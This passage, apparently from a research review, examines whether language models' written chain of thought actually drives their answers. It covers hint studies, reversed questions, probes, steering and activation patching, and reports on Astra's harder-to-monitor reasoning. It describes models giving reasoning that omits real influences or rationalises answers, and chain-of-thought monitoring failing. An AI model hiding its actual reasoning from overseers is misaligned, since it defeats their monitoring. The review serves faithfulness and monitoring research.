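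R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's test, almost twice the earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, which may explain some of the difference. The judge may also have used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the provider may have updated the model. In a companion paper, Young (2026) scored one set of responses in three ways and got overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. I would therefore treat these percentages as specific to the hints and judge used, not as fixed properties of the models.

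### Why the stated claims may still have mattered

A hint that the reasoning never mentions can still work through the claims the reasoning states. For example, a user's remark that the connection looks hopeless might shift the arrival time that the model writes and then reads. Leaving out the hint therefore doesn't prove that the reasoning was made up afterwards.

A factor that the model leaves out of its written steps can also affect the answer alongside them. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that must convert laboratory values into familiar units before it can diagnose a patient. The model may need to write down the conversions, while the patient's age affects the diagnosis at the end without being mentioned.

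They tested models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families on hard classification tasks. They counted written reasoning as necessary for an answer if the model gave that answer less than 1% of the time when it had to respond immediately. To measure a factor's influence, they compared how often the model gave the answer with the factor present (p₁) and absent (p₀). If p₁ is 60% and p₀ is 45%, the total effect is 15 points, and the factor influenced at least

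(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 15/60 = 25%

of the answers given when it was present. This assumes that the model could have reached the answer without the factor's influence at most 45% of the time. The calculation does not identify which individual answers the factor influenced.

On a difficult diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that required written reasoning, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence. This is strong evidence that a model can need its written reasoning and still be influenced by something the reasoning doesn't mention. The result doesn't show which written claims the model used, because the test of whether an answer required reasoning removes the whole chain of thought.

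Some omissions may also be due to chance. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* drew 128 responses per question and estimated how likely a set of *k* responses was to include at least one that acknowledged the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the probability for the small model gemma-3-4b-it was close to 0.9 with 16 responses. The opinion may have influenced every response even though the model mentioned it only occasionally, or it may have played a different role in the responses that mentioned it. Sampling more responses made little difference for hints in metadata or in the formatting of examples, so chance does not explain those omissions well.

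### Asking the same question backwards

Hints are artificial, and a model may treat them differently from ordinary text. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) instead reverses ordinary comparison questions. Asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" in 198 of 200 responses, often on the grounds that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered "no" in 126 of 200, often on the grounds that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

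The researchers built 4,834 such pairs about places, people, books and films, and sampled ten responses to each question. They called a pair unfaithful if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- Its answers to that type of question leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that lean.

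The table gives the rates for 11 of the tested configurations and how often the model changed its line of argument within an unfaithful pair.

| Model | Unfaithful pairs | Of these, pairs with switched arguments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | 78.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | 28.1% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% | 41.2% |
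| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended thinking | 1.84% | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, short thinking budget | 0.04% | 0% |

Flaws in the questions may explain the lowest rates but are unlikely to explain the highest. When one of the researchers checked a sample of pairs that had passed their filters, about 2% still seemed ambiguous. Letting models answer "N/A" cut ChatGPT-4o's rate from 0.49% to 0.06%, but GPT-4o-mini's only from 13.49% to 12.81%. The bottom two rows represent just seven pairs and two pairs, so their zeros in the last column are weak evidence.

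If two answers contradict each other, at least one of the arguments behind them must have gone wrong. The way the arguments differ determines what the contradiction implies about the model's use of its claims. Suppose a model gives a film's release year as 1998 in one response and 2003 in the other, and each answer follows from the year stated. The wording of the question may have changed which year the model recalled, or a preference for answering "no" may have led it to state a year that supports that answer. In either case, the model could still have used the stated year to reach its answer.

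Switched arguments are better evidence that something unstated influenced the reasoning. If the hemisphere rule had settled the first question about the river and the salt flat, it should also have settled the second. The model did not use the rule there, which suggests that it chose its argument partly to suit the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues found that, in the median model with enough cases, 18% of unfaithful pairs had switched arguments without inconsistent facts, so differences in recall cannot explain them. Even then, the model may have used whichever argument it wrote. A bypass is clearest in the rarer cases where the model gives the same reasoning for both questions but fails to reverse its answer, because at least one of those answers does not follow from the claims before it.

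### Changing the question and the claim separately

An experimenter can separate the effect of a claim from the total effect by varying the question and the claim independently. In the train example, the experimenter combines each departure time with each arrival time. The experimenter stops the model after "it arrives at", inserts one of the two arrival times, and lets the model continue.

| Departure in the question | Arrival in the claim | Verdict if the model reads the claim | Verdict if it bypasses the claim | What the cell shows |
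|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:10 | 15:45 | missed by 5 minutes | missed by 5 minutes | whether the model keeps its original verdict when the experimenter inserts its own claim |
| 14:10 | 15:25 | caught with 15 minutes to spare | missed by 5 minutes | the effect of changing only the claim |
| 13:50 | 15:45 | missed by 5 minutes | caught with 15 minutes to spare | the effect of changing only the question |
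| 13:50 | 15:25 | caught with 15 minutes to spare | caught with 15 minutes to spare | whether the model reaches the new verdict when question and claim agree |

Suppose the model concludes "miss" in 100%, 30%, 60% and 0% of samples, from the top row to the bottom. Changing both the question and the claim lowers the rate by 100 points, changing only the claim lowers it by 70, and changing only the question lowers it by 40. The two separate effects add up to more than 100 points because the effect of each change depends on whether the other is made. With the new departure time in the question, changing the claim lowers the rate from 60% to 0%, or 60 points instead of 70. An experimenter should therefore report all four rates rather than a single percentage for "reliance on the claim".

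The design can also show when either the question or the claim is enough to produce a conclusion. A cautious model might conclude "miss" whenever at least one of them points that way, giving rates of 100%, 100%, 100% and 0%. If both pointed to "miss" at first, changing only one would have no effect, so a researcher who tested each change separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applies the same logic to hints and whole chains of thought. It measures the direct effect by adding the hint to the question while keeping the original reasoning, and the indirect effect by leaving the hint out of the question but using reasoning written with the hint present. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the indirect effect on the hinted answer was positive for all three small models on all three datasets. The study tried to exclude reasoning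 that mentioned the professor, but its automatic judge found only 31% of the mentions that human labelers identified. For Qwen-3-32B with a metadata hint, the indirect effect was negative, meaning that the reasoning written with the hint present made the hinted answer less likely, which the total effect alone would not have shown.

The four cells still cannot distinguish recomputation from a common source, because changing the departure time in the question also changes any internal result that the model forms before it writes the claim. An experimenter could instead leave the question alone and add a correction after the claim, such as "the train actually left at 13:50". The activations before the correction stay the same, so if the verdict changes, the model must have used the new information after writing the claim. But the correction strongly encourages the model to recalculate, so the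 result would show that it can recalculate, not that it did so originally.

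## Can probes show that the claim was used?

Neither editing the claim nor changing the question easily distinguishes recomputation from a common source. A probe can help because it can read the network's activations before the model writes the claim, though it cannot show on its own that the model used the claim. It can show whether the conclusion was already decodable at that point, meaning that a classifier could predict it from the activations.

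### Training a probe

To probe for the verdict in the train example, a researcher collects several thousand timetable questions, lets the model answer them all, and saves the activations at the last token before each claim. Each saved list of numbers, h, gets the label 1 if the model went on to conclude "miss" and 0 if it concluded "catch". A linear probe then computes

p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

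The term w·h is the sum of the activations, each multiplied by its own weight, and b is a constant. The sigmoid turns w·h + b into p, a number between 0 and 1 that is the predicted probability of "miss". Training adjusts w and b to bring p close to the labels and leaves the language model unchanged.

Because h contains thousands of numbers, a probe can fit accidental patterns in its training examples, so researchers score the probe on questions held out from its training. A common score is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen "miss" case above a randomly chosen "catch" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

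If the held-out questions resemble the training questions, a probe can still succeed by memorizing. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to check for this. A control task for the train example could randomly assign each departure time a fixed label, "miss" or "catch", so a probe can succeed only by memorizing each time's label. If the probe does almost as well on these random labels as on the real ones, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the network.

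### Why decoding does not prove use

A probe can pass both checks and still mislead. Suppose that three of the numbers in h hold the departure time, the journey time and the connection time in minutes: 850 for 14:10, then 95, then 940 for 15:40. A probe with weights of 1, 1 and −1 on those numbers, and b = 0, computes

850 + 95 − 940 = 5, and sigmoid(5) ≈ 0.993

so it predicts "miss". If the departure moves to 13:50, the total becomes −15 and p is almost 0. This probe would get nearly every held-out question right, although the network has only stored the facts in the question and the probe has done the sum.

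A network may compute a result without using it, as apparently happened with the value that the probe partly read in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*. Placing the probe after the claim helps even less. Once the model has written "15:45", later activations may contain that time just because it is in the text, even if the verdict doesn't depend on it.

### Answers decodable before the reasoning starts

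Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, probed five small, now old models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models judged whether a statement contained an anachronism, whether a sentence about sport was plausible, whether a social interaction was acceptable, and whether a conclusion followed from its premises. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers recorded the activations at the final colon. For each task, they used 500 questions to compute a probe direction w, the average activation before "yes" answers minus the average before "no" answers. They then scored another 500 questions by how closely the activations matched the direction of w.

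The AUC was at least 0.988 for every model on anachronisms, but ranged from 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. The answer was therefore least predictable in advance on logical deduction, which was also the task where written reasoning helped most. Written reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6% on logical deduction, compared with 87.4% to 87.8% on anachronisms.

The researchers then steered the models by adding a multiple of w to the activations at every token after the prompt. This reversed the answer in more than half of cases. As a control, they added random directions of the same length at right angles to w. Strong random steering also reversed up to about half of the answers, the rate expected from guessing between two options, but w was more effective for every model and task.

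The direction w influences answers, but the test doesn't show that the activations at the colon had already fixed them, because the steering continued throughout the reasoning and the answer. It could have changed the written claims, the conclusion or both. Cox and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to sort the reasoning behind the reversed answers. Some responses stated false premises that supported the new answer, which they call confabulation. Others stated true premises and drew a conclusion that did not follow, which they call non-entailment. In the train example, a model steered towards "catch" might confabulate an arrival at 15:30, or it might write 15:45 and still conclude that the traveller catches the connection.

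Cox and colleagues treat non-entailment as evidence of a route that bypasses the written reasoning, and it is good evidence for the non-entailed responses. But when a model confabulates, its false claim may well have influenced its answer, in which case the steering worked partly through the text.

### Tool calls decided in advance

The models in that study were not trained to reason at length, and steering had little success in the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tried. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger effects in two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a function that sets the volume. Before the models generated their first reasoning token, logistic probes of the kind described above predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.90 for both models on each of two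 benchmarks.

To steer the model, the researchers again subtracted one average activation from another, then added the result to the model's activations while it read the prompt and wrote its response. In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available controlled the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play songs. After steering, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100. The table shows how often the strongest steering changed the decision in sets of 100 held-out cases.

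| Model and benchmark | Written reasoning | Tool calls suppressed | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | on | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | off | 18% | 29% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | on | 26% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | off | 20% | 27% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | on | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | on | 58% | 79% |

Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. Esakkiraja and colleagues conclude that the models encode their choice early and that the reasoning often rationalizes it. But steering Qwen3-4B worked better with written reasoning than without it. If the reasoning were only a justification added afterwards, switching it off should have made little difference. The written reasoning may have contributed to the effect, or it may only have given the steering more tokens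 to act on.

### Easy recall and hard problems

The two studies so far used choices between two options. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed two much larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, through four-option exam questions. At each point in the reasoning, they estimated the final answer in three ways:

- A probe predicted it from the activations so far.
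- The researchers cut the reasoning short and made the model answer immediately.
- A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and judged which answer, if any, the reasoning had indicated.

Ordinary linear probes, which read one token at a time, did little better than guessing. The researchers instead used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token and pool the activations accordingly. A simple probe's failure is therefore poor evidence that a network lacks the information.

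On MMLU-Redux, a broad exam that mostly tests recall, the attention probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, long before the second model could identify an answer in the text. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the second model's accuracy rose, where 0 means they rose at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, this difference averaged 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between the benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

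Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps deliberating in writing without revealing an answer it is already confident in. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux, and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, at similar accuracy. This supports their description for recall questions, since much of the omitted text was evidently unnecessary for getting the right answer. The gap between when the probe and a reader can identify the answer is weaker evidence about whether individual claims were used, because it measures when the text reveals the answer. A model could use every premise it writes and still withhold its answer until the last line.

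Other studies look for the point in a trace after which the answer stops changing. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* found that, in a grid world, the median commitment to an action came with 50.6% of the trace remaining. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) examined mathematical reasoning by gpt-oss-20b, among other cases. Almost all of the model's traces began without a confident guess. Many then went straight to the final answer, while others passed through one or more different answers first. After the commitment boundary, nearly all guesses matched the final answer, and the paper concludes that the later steps seem to have no causal influence on that answer.

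The guess changes before the boundary, which makes it likely that the earlier reasoning contributed to the answer. The unchanging guess afterwards is harder to interpret, because the later steps could have helped keep it unchanged. Still, the position of a claim clearly matters. A model may need an arrival time that it writes before commitment but not use that time when repeating it in a closing check.

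### Arithmetic computed along the way

*LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026) found almost no sign of early answers in a task that requires exact numbers. A typical problem gives A = 1 + B and B = 2 + 3 and asks for A. The model writes out the equations, states that B = 5, substitutes it, and states that A = 6. The researchers trained a separate probe for each variable, layer and token position on 10,000 problems and tested the probes on 2,000 others. No equation appeared in both sets, so a probe could not rely on having memorized that 2 + 3 = 5.

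Before the reasoning began, the best probes for A were right between 17.8% and 26.0% of the time across nine models. All values were single digits, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. During the reasoning, accuracy rose to at least 93%, typically a few tokens before the number appeared in the text. When the researchers added an equation that the answer did not require, the probes' accuracy on its value never exceeded 44% in Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that the model did not compute it.

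Kudo and colleagues conclude that the models compute their answers as they write and that the written reasoning faithfully reflects this computation. The probe results make it unlikely that the models had the answer before they began the reasoning, though it could have been stored in a form that a linear probe cannot read. The results do not show that the model read "B = 5" when it calculated A, because it could have added 2 and 3 again. The researchers therefore also replaced activations. Once the reasoning was complete, changing activations in the reasoning could alter the final answer, but changing those in the original question could not.

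### Does difficulty explain the disagreement?

| Study | Task | Possible answers | Decodability before reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | spotting anachronisms | 2 | AUC of 0.988 or more |
| Cox and colleagues | logical deduction | 2 | AUC of 0.69 to 0.88 |
| Esakkiraja and colleagues | calling a tool or not | 2 | AUC above 0.90 |
| Boppana and colleagues | recall questions | 4 | high accuracy |
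| Boppana and colleagues | graduate-level science | 4 | accuracy near chance |
| Kudo and colleagues | two-step arithmetic | 10 | accuracy of 18% to 26% |

Difficulty accounts for much of the pattern. *Reasoning Theater* provides the best evidence by comparing different models on the same questions. At the start of the reasoning on MMLU-Redux, probes did about as well as guessing on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, but were already highly accurate on the full 671-billion-parameter model. The large model may be able to answer from memory some questions that the small one has to reason through.

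The type of model seems to matter less. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, shows both patterns, depending on the exam. The reasoning models that chose tools had early leanings similar to those of the older models that judged anachronisms.

But difficulty can't be the whole explanation. In the arithmetic study, probes could read the value of B before the model wrote its reasoning in at most 67% of cases, even in a model with 32 billion parameters. Finding B only required adding two digits, which a model that size can hardly need written steps to do. The model had seen three worked examples that wrote the sum out, so it may have put off the calculation until it reached that step. By contrast, a model may judge a sentence implausible as it reads it. In the studies with two possible answers, a probe can also score well by detecting only a vague leaning toward one of them, and AUC and accuracy are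 not directly comparable.

### From an early answer to an idle claim

A probe can decode a conclusion early whether or not the model later uses its written claim to reach that conclusion. Suppose that a probe predicts "miss" almost perfectly before the model writes the arrival time. The network might work out 15:45 internally, write it down, and then compare the written time with 15:40. The probe would succeed by decoding the internal 15:45, although the verdict depended on the written sentence.

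The probe may also be detecting features of the question instead of a decision. Cox and colleagues argue that their probes pick up general concepts such as "implausible", from which an observer can infer the answer. In the tool study, half of the second benchmark is designed to consist of requests that no available tool can meet, so a probe could score well by detecting the mismatch between request and tool. Steering along the probe's direction might then change how the model represents the request, and the model would still reach its decision by reasoning about that request.

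Early leanings can also change. In the tool study, the probes' accuracy dropped about 5% of the way into the reasoning before recovering, and their predictions at the start and end agreed in just over 80% of cases. The disagreements may include both probe errors and real changes in the model's leaning. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition of commitment, which excludes early answers that later change. The researchers asked for the answer directly at successive points in written arithmetic, and counted the model as committed only once that answer and all later ones were correct. If the answers are right, wrong, wrong, right and right, the model commits at point 4. By this measure, commitment came near the end of the reasoning, even where the model could often answer correctly from the question alone.

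A claim can make a model's conclusion more consistent without changing it, even when a probe could already predict that conclusion before the claim was written. If the model answers "miss" 80% of the time when it must answer immediately and 100% of the time after writing "15:45", the claim has raised the rate by 20 percentage points. The claim may also supply detail. The activations may already indicate that the traveller will probably miss the connection, but the model may be unable to calculate by how many minutes without the written time.

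Combining probes with edits to the claim would be more informative than using either method alone. An experimenter could record the probe's prediction of the verdict before the claim, edit the claim, and compare cases where the probe's confidence was high with cases where it was low. If the edit reversed the verdict even in high-confidence cases, the claim still influenced the verdict despite the model's early leaning.

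### Computation that leaves no text

Models may rely less on written steps as they become able to do more computation before each token. The position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that long chains of dependent steps must pass through the written reasoning in an ordinary transformer, the architecture behind most language models, because it has a fixed number of layers.

On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* put this limit in the news by reporting that OpenAI had built GPT-6 Astra with "recurrent depth", which lets a model do more of its thinking between tokens. The report relied on an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*).

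The technique, also known as a looped transformer, sends the activations through the same layers more than once. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, illustrates it with Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model with 22 layers. After the first pass, the activations go through all 22 layers again, so each token gets 44 rounds of processing with the weights of 22. This weakens one reason for writing results down, which is to make them available to the lower layers. If the network has worked out the arrival time after round 20, a second pass increases the number of remaining rounds in which later tokens can retrieve it from two to 24.

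It is unclear how much this applies to Astra. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) describes experts who feared that other companies would extend the method until models' reasoning became completely opaque. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a model from 2023. Raschka thinks Astra probably uses looping, but notes that OpenAI had not confirmed it and that twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's statement. He also doubts that looping explains the less informative reasoning, since more capable models tend to need fewer written steps.

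OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra acknowledges that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and calls for auditing methods that go beyond reading it. The trend also has causes other than looping. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that models reason better without written steps when their base models predict text better, and that some architectural changes have the same effect. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) compiles more evidence for the link with text prediction.

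Editing the text remains a valid test however many times the activations go through the layers. But a newer model may easily recalculate what an older one had to read, so a result from one generation may not hold for the next. The model may also stop writing the arrival time, which leaves the experimenter no claim to edit. Probes could look for the unwritten step, but they require access to the activations, which outside researchers do not have for Astra.

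## What do interventions on internal activations show?

Activation patching can show what depends on a model's activations by replacing activations in one run with those recorded in another. A probe can't show this because it reads activations without changing them. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The experimenter saves one component's activations on that sentence and inserts them while the model processes "The Colosseum is in". If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably matters for recalling where a landmark is.

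### Patching the arrival time

In the train example, where the connection leaves at 15:40, the experimenter can patch the claim as follows:

1. Run the model on the question followed by "it arrives at 15:30", and save the activations at the tokens of "15:30".
2. Run it on the same question followed by "it arrives at 15:45".
3. At one layer of this second run, replace the activations at the tokens of "15:45" with the saved ones.
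4. Let the remaining layers and later tokens run normally, and record the verdict.

The two times must have the same number of tokens so that the positions match. If the model now concludes that the traveller catches the connection, its later computation used the patched activations.

A patch at layer 20 can't undo the effect of information that has already passed from "15:45" to later tokens at lower layers. A patch to the tokens' initial numbers, before any layer has processed them, has the same effect as editing the text. An experimenter can patch one layer at a time to find roughly where the arrival time passes to later tokens, because the patch should stop working above that point. Like a text edit, a successful patch shows that the conclusion depends on the sentence, but it also shows where in the network the information was when it affected the conclusion.

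Patching can also test whether a claim and a later verdict share a common source inside the model, which text edits cannot isolate. Suppose an experimenter takes the activations at the last token before the arrival time from a run where the train leaves at 13:50. They insert these into the run where it leaves at 14:10, then set the arrival time in the model's claim to "15:45". The question and the claim both imply a missed connection, and only the patched activations point to catching it. If the verdict changes to "catch", those activations influenced it without passing through the written time.

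### Scoring a patch

Researchers also call this kind of patch an interchange intervention. Before running it, the experimenter works out which conclusion should follow if the patched activations carry the claim. Interchange intervention accuracy is then

accuracy = patched runs that reach the predicted conclusion / all patched runs

If 130 of 200 patched runs reach the predicted verdict, the accuracy is 0.65. The two claims in each pair should imply different verdicts, because if they implied the same verdict in 100 of the 200 pairs, a patch that did nothing would score 0.5.

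This accuracy counts only complete reversals. An experimenter can measure smaller shifts with the log-odds, ln(P(miss) / P(catch)), which is positive when "miss" is more likely and negative when "catch" is more likely.

An experimenter can also use the log-odds to separate direct from indirect effects. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) define the total effect of changing a variable as the change in the output when everything downstream can respond. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter changes the variable but holds all others at their original values. To measure the indirect effect, the experimenter leaves the variable alone and gives the intermediate variables the values they would have taken after the change. Here the variable is the departure time, and the intermediate variables are the activations at the claim, across all layers. The log-odds in this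 table are invented.

| Departure in the question | Activations at the claim | Log-odds of "miss" |
|---|---|---|
| 14:10 | from the 14:10 run, "15:45" | 4 |
| 13:50 | from the 14:10 run, "15:45" | 3 |
| 14:10 | from the 13:50 run, "15:25" | −2 |
| 13:50 | from the 13:50 run, "15:25" | −3 |

total effect = −3 − 4 = −7

direct effect = 3 − 4 = −1

indirect effect = −2 − 4 = −6

Most of the effect passes through the claim's tokens. Changing only their activations shifts the model's odds from about 55 to 1 for "miss" to about 7 to 1 for "catch". The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect here because they do not interact, but in other cases they often interact.

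An effect through the claim's tokens may not come from the claim itself, because in the 13:50 run the network may have stored other things at those tokens, such as a verdict it had already computed. The first patch avoids this problem by using the same question in both runs, so the activations at the claim differ only because the written time differs.

Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, turn mediation into a single score. They replaced the activations at the reasoning tokens with activations from a run without reasoning, and measured the fall in the log-probability of a reference answer, D_cot. They then did the same at an equal number of other tokens to get a control, D_ctrl. When at least one of these falls is above zero, the score is in effect

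score = max(0, D_cot − D_ctrl) / (D_cot + D_ctrl)

For example, falls of 3 and 1 would give a score of 0.5. The average score over eight prompts was about 0.14, and four prompts scored 0. The researchers conclude that answers usually bypass the reasoning, but the evidence is weak. Their model had only half a billion parameters and gave every reference answer a probability below one in 200,000 even before the patch. In two of the four prompts that scored 0, patching the control tokens also had large effects, so the patches may simply have disrupted the model. Averaging over layers also hid some effects. One arithmetic problem averaged 0.08 but reached the maximum score of 1 at some layers.

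### The belief-action gap

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* combines probes, text edits and activation edits in one setting. An agent running on gpt-oss-20b moves around a 9-by-9 grid containing walls, a goal, a locked door and its key. At each step it receives the whole grid as text, but not its earlier moves, then reasons and moves left, right, up or down. The researchers know the true state and the best moves, so they can distinguish an agent that represents its surroundings wrongly from one that represents them correctly but chooses a bad move.

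Probes were trained to predict the agent's position, whether it held the key and whether the door was open, then tested on states left out of training. Before the reasoning, the key and door probes were always right, and the position probe was within one cell 95.5% of the time. After the reasoning, the key probe was right 89.5% of the time and the door probe 88.6%, while the position probe was within one cell only 60.8% of the time.

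To measure whether actions matched these decoded beliefs, the researchers used the agent's choices to estimate how much it valued each state. The belief-action gap is the expected value of the best move under the decoded belief, minus the expected value of the move the agent made. In one constructed example, moving up has an expected value of 3.95, but the agent moves right, which has an expected value of 2.47, so the gap is 1.48. Across 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.467 for moves the researchers forced before any reasoning and 0.268 for moves made after reasoning.

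The agent's moves therefore seemed to fit its decoded beliefs better after reasoning, even though the beliefs had become less precise. But the measure is rough, since the estimated values predicted only 29.2% of held-out moves before the reasoning and 45.2% after it, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of the fall in the gap may come from this improvement in prediction.

The researchers also interrupted the reasoning at many points and made the model choose a move. This forced choice changed an average of six times before it settled, about halfway through the reasoning in the median decision. In the 753 decisions where the model explicitly wrote its final choice, the forced choice almost always settled before the model wrote it, with a median lead of 523 tokens.

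Corrected beliefs explained few of these changes. In a smaller set of decisions, the researchers followed each sentence of the reasoning with six yes-or-no questions about nearby walls, the key and the door. The preferred move changed 682 times, but an answer switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. The questions did not cover the route to the key or the goal, so the model may still have been revising its plan.

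In the three most striking cases, the agent walked into a wall even though the model, when asked, correctly reported that the direction it had chosen was blocked. The model gave that answer in a separate run, not in the reasoning that led to the move, and it may have worked out that the way was blocked only because the question prompted it to check. These cases therefore do not establish that the model ignored a claim it had stated. The researchers picked them because they were failures, so the cases also do not show how often such failures happen.

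### Text edits against activation edits

In the same study, editing the reasoning text had much larger effects than editing activations. The researchers gave the model the grid from one decision and part of the reasoning from another decision that had ended in a different move. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that the transplanted reasoning had originally led to, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move it had originally made on that grid.

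They then added one sentence saying that, on a second look at the grid, the model's second choice was the correct move. For the activation edits, they either added a steering direction associated with another move at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning so far, or replaced some or all of the activations there with those from a run that favoured another move.

| Edit | Choice switched to the intended move |
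|---|---|
| Added sentence, probability of final move below 0.70 | 100% |
| Added sentence, probability 0.70 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| Added sentence, probability 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| Added sentence, probability 0.95 or more | 62.5% |
| Steering direction | 3.6% |
| Random direction of the same length | 3.6% |
| Replacing a small subspace of the activations | 0% |
| Replacing all activations at the 12 tokens | 20.8% |

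The first four rows show the probability the model gave, before the edit, to the move it eventually made. A neutral sentence that named no move changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases, so the content of the added sentence mattered. But the sentence that did name a move stated the conclusion, so the model could copy the move without inferring anything. A better test of inference would be to add a false claim about a wall and see whether the model changed its route.

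The comparison between text and activations is also uneven because an added sentence is available to every layer, while the activation edits left the rest of the reasoning in the model's context. The researchers chose the 12-token window because a classifier could predict from it how decisive the model was, but decisiveness does not identify which move the model prefers. They also had no steering direction known to work on this model, so they could not tell whether the method failed or the model did not use the information. They acknowledge that the failed edits do not establish the second explanation.

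Replacing the whole window had a content-specific effect. It changed the model's choice in 25.0% of cases, and in 20.8% of cases the new choice was the intended one. If the patch had only disrupted the model, the new choices should have been spread more evenly over the three other moves.

### What a single reasoning token can elicit

A patch can succeed without showing what the model used in the original run. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested two small, now old models on grade-school word problems. Each model solved a problem step by step in one run and was told to give only the final number in another. They took the activations of one reasoning token at one layer of the first run, inserted them at the last token of the second prompt, and let the model continue. They repeated this for every reasoning token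 at about half the layers.

Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of the problems with reasoning and 8.7% without. For 99.5% of the problems, at least one patch led to the right answer, including nearly all of those that the model had got wrong with reasoning. That figure is high partly because each problem allowed many attempts. Individual patches succeeded about 20% to 31% of the time, depending on layer depth. In a sample of 100 problems, 20.7% of the successful patches still worked when the researchers replaced their activations with random vectors of the same length.

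Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the activations encode enough information to solve the problem, but in many cases the patch may only have made the model resume writing out its reasoning. Patched models were right 62.5% of the time when they wrote out full reasoning and 10.8% of the time when they gave only a final answer, which is not much better than with no patch.

In one problem, a plane travels 1,200 miles in 3 hours, and the question is how many additional hours it needs for another 2,000 miles. In its original reasoning, the model found 5 hours but then wrongly subtracted the first 3. After activations from the word "Rate" were patched in, the model wrote out the speed, divided 2,000 by 400 and answered 5. The patched activations need not have contained the 5, because the model calculated it again in the text.

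The success rates of patches from different tokens also suggest that the model reasons anew after a patch. In Llama, patches from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with 19.2% for patches from the results of calculations, and tokens from the first quarter of the reasoning did better than those from the last. If the patches mostly delivered a finished answer, results and late tokens should have done best. Late tokens recovered the most problems only when the researchers let the model generate fewer than 25 new tokens, which left little room for reasoning.

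Patches also succeeded more often on problems the model had originally solved. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher patch success rate than a randomly chosen unsolved one 82% of the time. This could mean that correct reasoning carries more useful information, as the researchers suggest, but the same pattern would appear if patches worked better on easier problems.

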